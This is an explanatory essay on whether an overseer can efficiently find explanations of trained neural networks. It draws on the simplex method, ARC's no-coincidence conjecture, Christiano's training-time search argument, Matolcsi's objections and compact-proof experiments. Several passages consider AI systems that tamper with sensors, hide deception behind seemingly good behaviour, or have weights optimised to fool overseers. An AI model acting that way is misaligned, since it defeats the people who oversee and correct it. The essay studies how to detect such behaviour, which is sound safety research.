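For decades, mathematicians were in the overseer's position with the simplex method, because nobody could explain why it solved linear programs so quickly. A linear program asks for the best choice of several quantities under a list of limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the labour and materials it has. The permitted choices form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and if there is a best choice, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method starts at a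 corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better one, until no neighbouring corner is better. Each move is called a pivot step. A student can follow all of this and prove that the corner where the method stops is optimal.

People first used the method in early 1948, according to Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. In practice, the number of pivot steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which the method can take exponentially many steps. Their construction asks for the largest possible value of x_d, given that x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and every later variable satisfies

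εx_{j−1} ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − εx_{j−1},

where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2.

With three variables and ε = 1/4, the permitted points form a slightly squashed cube. The best corner, (0, 0, 1), is next to the starting corner, (0, 0, 0), so one step would be enough. But a simplex method only requires each step to increase x₃, so it can visit all eight corners on the way, with x₃ rising through 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. With 50 variables, the corresponding path visits about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ corners. Researchers have since found bad cases for almost every major pivot rule, which is the method's rule for choosing the next corner.

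Theorists then proved that the method is fast on average over random linear programs, but real problems have a recognisable structure that random ones lack. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst linear program they can, random noise with standard deviation σ slightly changes every number in the constraints, and the theorist averages the running time over the noise.

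Spielman and Teng analysed a version of the method that follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a plane. This version takes at most as many pivot steps as the shadow has corners, and they proved that the expected number of corners is polynomial when noise is added. The usual interpretation is that the bad cases depend on exact details that a small disturbance destroys.

This was a breakthrough, but it didn't explain the speed people saw in practice. For a problem with d variables and n constraints, the bound was roughly n⁸⁶d⁵⁵σ⁻³⁰ steps. With 10 variables, 20 constraints and σ = 0.01, that is about 10²²⁷ steps, ignoring constant factors, even though a problem of that size has at most 184,756 corners.

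Bach and Huiberts reduced the main term to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4), which is about 38,000 for the same problem, again without constants. Earlier proofs relied on the noise to keep the plane from lining up badly with the solid. Bach and Huiberts instead choose one of the plane's two directions at random, which makes bad alignment unlikely. They also prove that no simplex method can do much better in its dependence on σ.

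Even a nearly optimal theorem can leave the practical success unexplained. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, give several reasons to think that this one does:

- In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero. The noise in smoothed analysis makes all of them nonzero. If only the nonzero entries get noise, Klee and Minty's construction still defeats a well-known pivot rule.
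- Solver manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible, but the theorem promises faster solutions when there is more noise.
- In one standard test problem, changing the untidy-looking coefficients of a single constraint by as little as 0.1% made the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. The digits looked random but evidently mattered.

Bach and colleagues studied textbooks, manuals and source code, and interviewed people who write solvers. They then proved that the method takes polynomial time, on average over its own random choices, when it includes features that good solvers share, such as sensible scaling of the input, tolerance for tiny violations of the constraints, and small deliberate shifts in the limits. Theorists had often considered such features incidental. An overseer could make the same mistake by removing the details that make a recovered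 algorithm work in order to make it easier to read.

Fifty-three years passed between the first use of the simplex method and smoothed analysis, and people are still improving the explanation. A procedure can therefore be completely legible, widely used and heavily studied for half a century without a satisfactory theory. The delay depended on how many people worked on the problem and when somebody had the right idea, so it doesn't give a lower bound on the computation needed to find such a theory. A systematic search might have been much quicker or much slower. The case is also famous partly because the explanation took so long, which makes it weak evidence about how hard a typical procedure is to explain.

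The missing theory did less harm than it might have because users could check each answer. A short calculation confirms that a proposed solution to a linear program is optimal. An overseer needs a theory more when answers can't be checked individually, as with market forecasts.

### Whether there is always a reason

All of this assumes that there is a theory to find. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, proposes a "no-coincidence principle", by which an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. He gives the example of

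e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…,

which misses a whole number by less than a million-millionth. Someone who knew nothing more about this number would think it an astonishing accident. But number theorists can write it as a series that begins with 640320³ + 744, and the remaining terms are tiny.

A surprising fact can have an explanation that falls short of a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand informally why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Gowers also finds some facts surprising but not surprising enough to demand an explanation, such as the six consecutive 9s within the first 800 decimal places of π. He restricts the principle to natural statements, and admits that he has no complete account of when a surprise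 needs an explanation.

#### A version for circuits

Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never send two different inputs to the same output. The circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

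If n is 10, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs as though at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024),

or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. In general, 2²ⁿ inputs end in n zeros, about 2ⁿ of them should produce such an output, and the chance of none is roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

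Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns a string of zeros at the end into a string of ones, which explains the coincidence immediately. Neyman conjectures that something similar is true of every circuit with the property. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time procedure V, the verifier, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- if P(C) is true, some string of polynomial length makes V accept;
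- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no string makes V accept.

The advice explains by identifying structure in the circuit, but V doesn't have to be certain that P(C) is true. Suppose n = 10 again, and the first ten bits pass through unchanged while the circuit thoroughly shuffles the other twenty. Only the middle ten bits can then affect the result, which leaves 1,024 cases, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 37%. So V should accept once the advice identifies the unchanged bits, even though most circuits of this kind don't have the property. These mistakes are tolerable because very few random circuits leave ten bits unchanged.

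This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC agrees with most complexity theorists that NP and coNP differ.

The team had to discard simpler versions of the conjecture. One took "the circuit always outputs 1" as the coincidence. A verifier could then ignore the advice, try a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. This would satisfy the conjecture without explaining why the circuit always outputs 1.

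#### Existing is not the same as being found

If Neyman's conjecture is true, every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly. The conjecture doesn't limit how long it takes to find that explanation, and trying every possible string is feasible only when the explanation is very short. The person who built a circuit might know the explanation because they put the structure there, while someone who received only a scrambled version of the circuit might have no practical way to recover it.

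Christiano's hope that explaining a behaviour takes little more work than finding it is therefore a separate assumption, and a less certain one. Gowers offers some support from mathematics, suggesting that greater coincidences are, on average, easier to explain. But mathematicians choose which coincidences to study, and there are exceptions. For example, e^(π√163) is extremely close to an integer, and explaining why takes advanced number theory.

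So far, researchers have little practical experience finding and using such explanations for computations. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Doubts about the conjecture

In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The evidence for it is modest. ARC looked at small reversible circuits with the property and found the structure responsible obvious in each case, but larger circuits might be different.

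ARC also proved a similar statement about triangles in random networks of points. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each possible link between different groups is present with probability 1/100. The expected number of triangles is about a million, give or take a few thousand. If a network has many times more than that, a computer can use a short piece of advice to verify that it is unusual, in time proportional to the number of links. The team considered this result fairly uninteresting, because such networks can contain only limited kinds of structure.

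One commenter objects that most mathematical facts have no reason beyond the calculation that confirms them. For instance, a simple program may happen to stop after exactly 100 steps. Neyman's colleagues agree that ordinary coincidences need no explanation. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities, and about ten of those will have a property that occurs 1% of the time. They chose the property P(C) because it is so unlikely that chance alone shouldn't produce even one example.

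This reply works only for large enough circuits. Neyman suggests using n² layers of n gates, where each gate has 40,320 possible forms. With n = 10, there are 1,000 gates and more than 2^15,000 ways to choose them. A random circuit has the property with probability about 2^(−1,477), so we should expect an enormous number of circuits to have it by chance. With n = 20, there are fewer than 2^250,000 circuits and the probability is about 2^(−1,500,000), so we should expect none. The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows, so the small cases don't refute it. But they show that a tiny probability isn't enough to guarantee that a circuit has the property for a reason, because the number of candidate circuits also matters.

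Another objection is based on Kurt Gödel's discovery that some short, true statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given system. ARC replies that a reason may be a heuristic argument, which makes a statement plausible without proving it. The commenter expects any formal system for such arguments to have blind spots of its own, and the exchange doesn't settle the matter. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) also finds a tension between Gowers's account of how mathematicians form beliefs and what complexity theorists know about proofs.

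The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A convincing counterexample would also be hard to produce. It would require an infinite family of circuits with the property and no short advice, but a proof that the whole family has the property could itself serve as advice. The conjecture could still be disproved indirectly, without identifying a particular family.

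*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, even a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, so the figure of 99% is less important than it looks.

For an overseer, the bigger gap is between these circuits and a trained network. ARC's interest in the conjecture comes from a broader belief that a network's surprisingly accurate predictions must have an explanation too. But even if every network has an explanation, much of it may be a very long list of facts the network has learned. When a commenter asked whether a huge compressed lookup table would count, Neyman replied that an explanation would have to contain regularities such as "Obama" usually following "Barack".

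### Relying on a good record

An overseer who has no theory of why a method works can still trust it because it has worked. People trusted the simplex method on this basis for decades, and Christiano thinks an overseer will have to trust many learned procedures the same way. Trusting a track record doesn't require the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, someone reasoning from the record would expect the excess to continue, whether or not there was a reason for it.

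The record covers only what somebody has checked. In the example with strong earnings, suppose the seven cases that the facts allow occur equally often. The market then rises 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, while the procedure forecasts 50%. It would take around 200 forecasts to notice the difference with reasonable confidence. Over the same period, on about one day in seven, none of the three events would happen, although the table implies that this is impossible. Someone who trusted the forecasts and then used the rest of the table to judge other risks would be badly wrong. The record shows that one entry is good, but the overseer still has to work out what the others mean and whether to believe them, which Christiano considers the hard part.

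A procedure's good track record can also stop applying when the inputs change. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, solves mathematics problems generated from a simple distribution, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Without knowing why the model succeeds, nobody knows which changes to the problems would make it fail. The measured rate applies to new problems only if they resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the model's success, and identifying those ways takes some theory.

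Explaining why a procedure works may not take a complete theory. Gowers describes a well-known puzzle in which someone marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same place. With one, two, three, four and five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number doubles with each new point up to five, but six points give 31 regions rather than 32.

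A rough argument shows that the doubling rule must fail, even before anyone draws the sixth point. Every region has at least one marked point or crossing on its boundary. Each marked point belongs to n regions and each crossing to four, so counting the points and crossings shows that there are at most n⁴ regions. Doubling eventually exceeds this limit. For 20 points it predicts 524,288 regions, but the limit is 160,000 and the true number is 5,036. The argument doesn't give the right formula, but it takes much less work than finding it.

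## Searching for explanations while the model is trained

An overseer who waits until training ends has little idea where to start looking for an explanation of the network. Christiano's best case for meeting the budget has the overseer start during training. If finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, the developer can search for both at the same time, and oversight takes a small multiple of the computation used for training.

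Searching blindly for an explanation after training is infeasible. There are 2ᴸ possible explanations that are L bits long, so each extra bit doubles the work. An explanation as large as GPT-3, at 16 bits per parameter, would be 2.8 trillion bits long, and no method could check all the candidates of that length.

There are just as many possible networks of that size, and training still finds a good one by making many small changes and getting a score after each. An overseer might be able to build the explanation in the same way, alongside the network.

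### From exhaustive search to gradient descent

Christiano set out the argument in a 2022 post for ARC. He assumed a formal definition of an explanation and a verifier, a program that scores how well a proposed explanation accounts for a behaviour. ARC was still trying to develop both. With these, finding an explanation becomes an ordinary search problem. Christiano also assumed that the explanation needs no more parameters than the model, and considered three ways of finding the model.

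The simplest way to train a model is to try every possible one. Finding a 40-bit model this way takes up to 1.1 trillion tries. Finding an explanation of at most 40 bits takes no more, so searching for both at most doubles the number of tries. It also at most doubles the computation if scoring an explanation takes about as much computation as scoring a model. However, nobody trains large networks by trying every possible model.

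In a local search, the developer tries small random changes to the model and keeps one that improves its score. Suppose the search builds a 10,000-bit model in 1,000 steps, and each step takes about 1,024 tries to find the right ten-bit change, for a total of about a million tries. If each change to the model requires a change of at most ten bits to the explanation, an overseer who updates the explanation after each step needs about another million tries. An overseer who waited until the end and guessed blindly would have 2^10,000 candidates to choose from, a number with 3,011 digits.

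The overseer gets this saving only by keeping up with training. If they miss five steps, they may have to find fifty bits at once, which takes up to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ tries instead of about 5,000. They would need fewer tries if the verifier gave credit for part of the missing explanation, but it might not.

The argument also works only if each small change in the model requires only a small change in the explanation. Christiano states this condition but doesn't prove it. It could fail if a network slowly developed a second mechanism for doing its task that barely affected the output until a change to a few weights made it dominant. The overseer would suddenly need an explanation of the whole second mechanism, and would have one only if they had been following it while it still seemed unimportant.

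In practice, engineers train networks with gradient descent, which uses the network's error to calculate which way to shift every weight at once. Christiano says this is more complicated to analyse, but that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too. This step is only a hope, because gradient descent needs a score that improves a little whenever the explanation gets a little better, and some searches have no such score. For example, someone who has correctly guessed 127 of the 128 bits of a good encryption key usually gets no sign that they are close.

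### Gliders

Christiano doesn't believe that explanations are always smaller than models. His counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps if nothing is in its way.

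In one example, scientists who don't know these rules have only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about once in a million steps, but the scientists see this once in 10,000 steps. They train a model that predicts the readings well. Internally, the model starts with a large random grid in which a tenth of the cells are alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the two sensors would record. The explanation for the pattern is that gliders form by chance and take 100 steps to travel from A to B.

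The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A glider is tiny, but explaining some other correlation might require a pattern of any size. Christiano supposes a pattern of 250 cells. At one bit per cell, a blind search for it would take 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many tries as a blind search for the rules. The overseer can't expect to learn the pattern in parallel with the rules, because the pattern contains more information.

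Christiano's fix takes into account the computation needed to run the model. Gliders affect the sensors only because they appear often in the model's random grid. With a tenth of the cells alive, a three-by-three block contains a particular arrangement of the glider about once in 150,000 times, so a grid of a million cells starts with about seven. Someone who simulates as many random cells as the model does will therefore come across gliders about as quickly. Christiano hopes that such a search could even take less computation than a single run of the model, which would make it negligible next to training, where the model is run a vast number of times.

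The same reasoning applies to the larger pattern. If 25 of its 250 cells are alive, the chance of finding it at any given place in the starting grid is about 5 × 10⁻³⁶, so no grid that anyone could simulate would contain it by chance. It could explain something the sensors recorded only if the rules tended to assemble it from simpler pieces, and then they would assemble it in the overseer's simulation too.

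This works well for a random grid, but the weights of a trained network are far from random. Training can select for structures that would never arise by chance, so simulating random networks wouldn't reveal them. To find these structures, the overseer has to follow the training step by step instead. Even in the Game of Life, the overseer also needs a verifier that can distinguish the glider from everything else that happens in the grid.

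Christiano combines the two arguments into a conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He calls it plausible and says he has found no clear counterexample, which is weaker support than a proof of even a special case.

### Telling good causes from bad

An explanation helps with the camera only if it separates actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the picture. This requires assuming that we can efficiently find a test that tells them apart, which Christiano calls "tractability of discrimination".

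If this assumption is false, training would not produce a reporter that can label new situations correctly, even if someone had correctly labeled a million others, because no program that does this is fast enough. It would then be misleading to say that the model knows about the tampering and only needs to be made to report it.

The Fermat primality test, which checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n, shows how this could happen. In his lecture notes, Andrew Sutherland gives the example of 341 = 11 × 31, which passes when a is 2. When a is 3, the remainder is 168, so 341 fails. But a Carmichael number such as 561 passes for every a, even though it is composite.

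There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so someone who tests numbers at random will rarely find one. But if they search for a number above 3 that always passes the test and is divisible by 3, they can find only Carmichael numbers, starting with 561, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. Similarly, if keeping people safe becomes very hard, a planner that searches for predicted smiling faces may find almost nothing but tampering.

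One of the better tests that mathematicians now have, the Rabin–Miller test, looks at steps on the way to Fermat's result. With a = 2 and n = 561, it goes as follows:

1. 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, as it would if 561 were prime.
2. Halving the exponent gives 2²⁸⁰, which also leaves remainder 1.
3. Halving it again gives 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves remainder 67.

The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If n is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo n are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of a fail to show that it's composite.

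Another test, a randomised version of one called AKS, uses polynomials. If n is prime, the matching coefficients of (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ leave the same remainder when divided by n. With a = 1 and n = 561, the coefficient of X³ is 29,269,240 in the first polynomial, which leaves remainder 187, and 0 in the second, so 561 is not prime. Calculating every coefficient would take too long for a large n, so the test treats some small power of X as equal to 1, which leaves only a few coefficients.

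Christiano, writing for ARC, worries because he knows of no mechanical way to get from Fermat's test to either of the two better tests. Both are more complex than Fermat's test, so training might find Fermat's test easily and never find the others. He would like a scheme that can describe a better test in fewer parameters than the original by pointing to parts of the original, for example with an instruction to randomise them. The scheme would have to produce something that mathematicians were slow to discover, without using any facts about numbers. He considers this difficult, and has focused on primality because it seems the most hopeless case.

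Christiano's other examples are easier. For instance, the determinant of a matrix can be zero because of where the matrix has zeros, as when a whole row is zero, or because its terms happen to cancel, as in 2 × 6 − 3 × 4. To find out which, we can replace the nonzero entries with random numbers and recalculate the determinant. It will still be zero if the positions of the zeros were responsible, and almost certainly won't be if the terms happened to cancel.

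He also considers an obfuscated program that outputs 1 if either of two smaller programs does. Discrimination is possible, because anyone with the key can undo the obfuscation and quickly test which of the two was responsible. This test may even take fewer bits to write down than the obfuscated program. But an overseer without the key has no practical way to find the test.

Christiano wants to settle discrimination before explanation. He expects that if someone comes to understand why discrimination is always tractable, a very similar argument will more likely than not work for explanations. If it isn't tractable, most other approaches to alignment are in trouble too, and he suggests three ways out:

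- Make the sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the task properly.
- Make them robust enough that only a system that is trying to tamper will succeed, and look for signs of trying.
- Show that any AI capable of such tampering must understand the world well enough to tell the two cases apart, and check that this holds for the systems people build.

Each of these relies on something specific to tampering, so it wouldn't help an overseer tell causes apart in general.

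### Recording structure as training adds it

The obfuscated program is also why ARC now wants to watch training. If a finished network were obfuscated, an overseer who saw only its weights might have no feasible way to recover the algorithm, but anyone who watched the obfuscation happen would have seen the original program and the key.

The group hopes to use this during training, according to a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher. Software would detect each new piece of structure as it appeared in the weights and turn it into advice for an estimator, which would predict the model's average behaviour from its weights. The developer would then train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

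The overseer's advice should then contain every fact the model has learned. Suppose a model learns that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer. If the advice contains both facts, the estimator will count the damage when it assesses a plan to manufacture the compounds, even if no human knows the chemistry. The advice should also include rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position.

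The researcher thinks that extracting all these facts from a finished model would be completely infeasible, but that it is probably possible during training. Theorems support the first claim only for deliberately obfuscated programs, and no theorem supports the second.

Nobody knows what form the advice should take. AlphaZero, a network that learned to play games without human examples, shows the difficulty. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describes the network completely, but you have to train AlphaZero again to get anything out of this description. The researcher suggests that the advice might include a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. A good description of how a network came about might then also be the right description of its structure, though he says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

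A developer can keep a record of training with little storage by saving the data, the code and the random seeds, and repeating the run when necessary, as long as the hardware does the arithmetic in exactly the same way. Saving every version of a trillion-weight network over 100,000 training steps, at two bytes per weight, would take 200 petabytes. Each repetition takes about as much compute as training, which is allowed if the compute budget is a constant multiple of that used for training.

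With a record of training, an overseer can see when a behaviour first appeared, which examples came just before it and which weights changed, but must still work out what those changes did. One step of gradient descent shifts almost every weight slightly, so the history may be as diffuse as the finished network. An ordinary network may never have been readable at any point in training, so the argument for watching it train is the same as for local search, that a small change should have a small explanation.

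The overseer also has to be present from the start of training. If a company further trains a model it built two years earlier, and nobody explained that model as it developed, the company might have to train a new one from scratch.

ARC plans to trust the data more than the model. It is willing to learn from samples how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, because nothing has optimised people's questions to fool the overseer, whereas training may have optimised the model's weights to do so. The researcher accepts that data poisoning is an exception, since an attacker would have planted misleading examples in the data.

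### What the explanation has to cover

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He later wrote a series of posts about the obstacles to those plans, and ARC shared the posts on its blog. His main worry is that nobody can say what the search should explain.

GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training data. Any deeper reason lies in American history and can't be found in the weights, so an explanation of the model has to include some facts without explaining them. But if it can also include "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as an unexplained fact, the overseer learns nothing about whether the model is deceptive.

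Asking for deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might try to derive Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't know. This could take arbitrarily more computation than training did, and the search might run out of computation before it reached anything to do with deception. ARC planned at the time to define a score that focused the search on what mattered, but Matolcsi saw no way to do this.

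He also pointed out that a model's success depends partly on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running code, part of the explanation is that the code interpreter works. If it searches the web, the explanation depends on what is on the web.

Christiano replied in 2026, after he returned to ARC, that the group had changed its position on the first problem. ARC used to think an explanation might have to accept some mathematical facts without explaining them, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. Now it aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a particular opponent, the overseer should be able to predict that figure from the program and the rules, more accurately than by playing a set of games.

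Facts without explanations are then needed only for data from the outside world, and Christiano wants these facts to be as simple as possible. A model needs very few parameters to represent that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should exclude it. The rule is sensible, but ARC hasn't yet tested whether it separates the two kinds of fact in a real network.

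He also thinks that the search no longer needs a score that decides what matters. He describes the estimator as a family of procedures,

G_m(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate, such as how often the model wins, π is the explanation, and m is the amount of computation available. A network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that serves for typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need up to n more bits of advice. All the accidental detail in the network's behaviour stays out of π, and the estimator deals with more of it as m increases.

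Requiring an explanation of all the structure the network has learned removes the need to choose what to explain, but makes the search more ambitious. Christiano acknowledges this, and sees it as an advantage that the resulting claim is easier to prove wrong.

The overseer again has to choose, this time which facts about the outside world to record. Christiano suggests recording roughly the facts the model itself uses, including that a calculator gives correct results. The overseer could then simply note that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth. He expects learning enough about the world to predict the model's score in training would capture everything the model could have learned from that score. He feels fairly good about this idea, but says ARC has worked on it less than on the other two.

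He offers no such answer for a model that builds another AI. ARC would try to give the model good alignment techniques, as it does for human researchers, but an explanation of the model wouldn't guarantee that the AI it built was safe.

### The odds in 2026

Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the odds that finding a good explanation is not too much harder than finding the phenomenon it explains at "less than 50-50". He is far more confident that good explanations exist.

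He is optimistic mainly because mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations as well. But mathematicians needed half a century to find even a partial explanation for the simplex method, and an overseer can't wait that long. They also had ideas of a kind that no automated search has yet been shown to produce.

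Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *Returning to ARC* lists three:

- find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently;
- do the same for models trained on real-world data, keeping what they learned about the world separate from how they compute;
- use the explanations to make accurate estimates, including for questions that sampling can't feasibly answer.

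Matolcsi put the chance at about 0%. He explained that, with so much at stake, he would have had to go back and work there if he had given any higher figure, so his estimate partly reflects a decision about his own career. Both men expect the full programme to fail.

One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, and Christiano replied that the two aren't really related. P = NP would help, because a computer could then find any short explanation that it could check quickly. But ARC doesn't need it to be true, because the overseer can watch the network develop and look for each part of the explanation as the corresponding part of the network appears. An NP-hard problem may come with no such history to help solve it.

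Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He has been too hopeful about timing before. In 2022 he expected significant progress within six months on checking whether a particular explanation accounts for a particular output, but four years later nobody had managed to state that idea as a precise conjecture.

The clearest sign of failure would be that ARC remains unable to explain very small networks. It can't yet explain the simplest networks it studies, from a collection called AlgZoo, to its own standard. These networks work on mathematical tasks with known inputs, so ARC can't blame a failure on facts about the outside world. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several networks doing different tasks. A method that worked for only one task would change his mind much less.

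A failed search could still be useful. In 2022 Christiano argued that even if finding explanations turned out to be intractable in general, interpretability researchers could use a precise definition to measure their progress, and could learn what makes the problem hard from specific examples where the search failed. But this assumes that ARC can define an explanation and use one after finding it, and ARC hasn't finished working out how to do either.

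A search that works on small networks might still be impractical for large ones, because the computation it needs could grow faster than the computation needed for training. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. This could be hard to notice at first. Suppose training takes T operations and the search takes T^1.1. The search would take 10 times as many operations as training for a network trained with 10¹⁰ operations and about 20 times as many for one trained with 10¹³, and researchers might attribute the difference to inefficient code. For a network trained with 10²⁶ operations, it would take about 400 times as many.

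## Settling for a bound or an estimate

An overseer without enough compute to explain a whole network may still have enough for a partial explanation. It then matters how much the guaranteed accuracy rises with each extra operation. For one small network, proving that it is right at least 95% of the time takes about sixteen times as many operations as proving that it is right at least 70% of the time. The overseer could also accept an estimate without a guarantee.

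### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures this trade-off on small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. The team trained 151 models on this version, each from different random starting weights, and another 604 for various values of K.

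They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each uses a model's weights to compute a percentage, with a mathematical argument that this percentage is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Checking the result requires repeating the computation, so the number of operations is a fair measure of the proof's length.

The simplest strategy is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This is manageable and gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible sequences of twenty numbers.

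Knowing how the models work makes most of these runs unnecessary. A model gives each number in the sequence a weight and copies a mixture of the numbers in proportion to their weights. Gross and colleagues found that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size, and grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. If the sequence is 50, 40, 40, 40, the 50 gets more than 99.99% of the weight. If it is 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53%, so the model has much less room for error.

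Because the output is a mixture, a proof can cover complicated sequences by checking simpler ones. For example, if the model is right on 50, 49, 49, 3 and on 50, 12, 12, 3, and on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 50, 49, 12, 3. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. It can also ignore their order by assuming the worst order. That leaves 178,816 cases, about 94 times fewer than before. Each case also takes far less work, because the proof multiplies the model's matrices once and reuses the results.

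| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever the model fails on one of the related simpler sequences, even though the model may well have got the original right.

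The last two strategies take the same number of operations, but one uses an extra piece of knowledge about the model. Suppose one part of a model contributes −y to a score and another contributes y + z, where y can be anything from 0 to 10 and z anything from 0 to 1. The total is z, so it never falls below 0. A proof that adds the worst value of each part separately gets −10 + 0, a useless lower bound of −10. Someone who knows that z barely affects the second part can subtract that part's average over z, y + ½, and add it to the first part. The first part is then always ½ and the second is at least −½, so the lower bound is 0, which is the true minimum.

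More understanding didn't always reduce the number of operations. Some strategies use extra facts about the models to avoid large matrix multiplications, which would save many operations on a bigger model. But with only 64 possible numbers, these strategies took about as many operations as the proof that gave the 70.2% bound, and their bounds were looser, in one case 28.3%.

Gross and colleagues also compared models on which the same strategy took the same number of operations. The bound tended to be tighter when the model more closely matched the team's description of it, but the closeness of the match accounted for at most about 41% of the variation in tightness. Tightness can therefore serve as a rough measure of an explanation's quality. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations because they test accuracy and simplicity together.

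### Small errors with no pattern

A model's attention weights come from multiplying several matrices together. In the Max-of-K models, each matrix is a very simple one plus a small remainder that looks like noise, and the product is also close to a simple matrix. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one at a time, the proof had to allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proved accuracy was worthless. The only way they knew to show that the remainders mostly cancel was to multiply out the full matrices, which was the work they were trying to avoid.

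The gap between a proven bound and a typical error can be large. For example, if a million errors are each +0.001 or −0.001, their total could be as high as 1,000, but it is typically about 1 if the signs are unrelated. A proven bound has to be at least 1,000 unless somebody can prove something about the signs. In a deep network, the errors from one layer also pass through the next, so the gap can grow with every layer.

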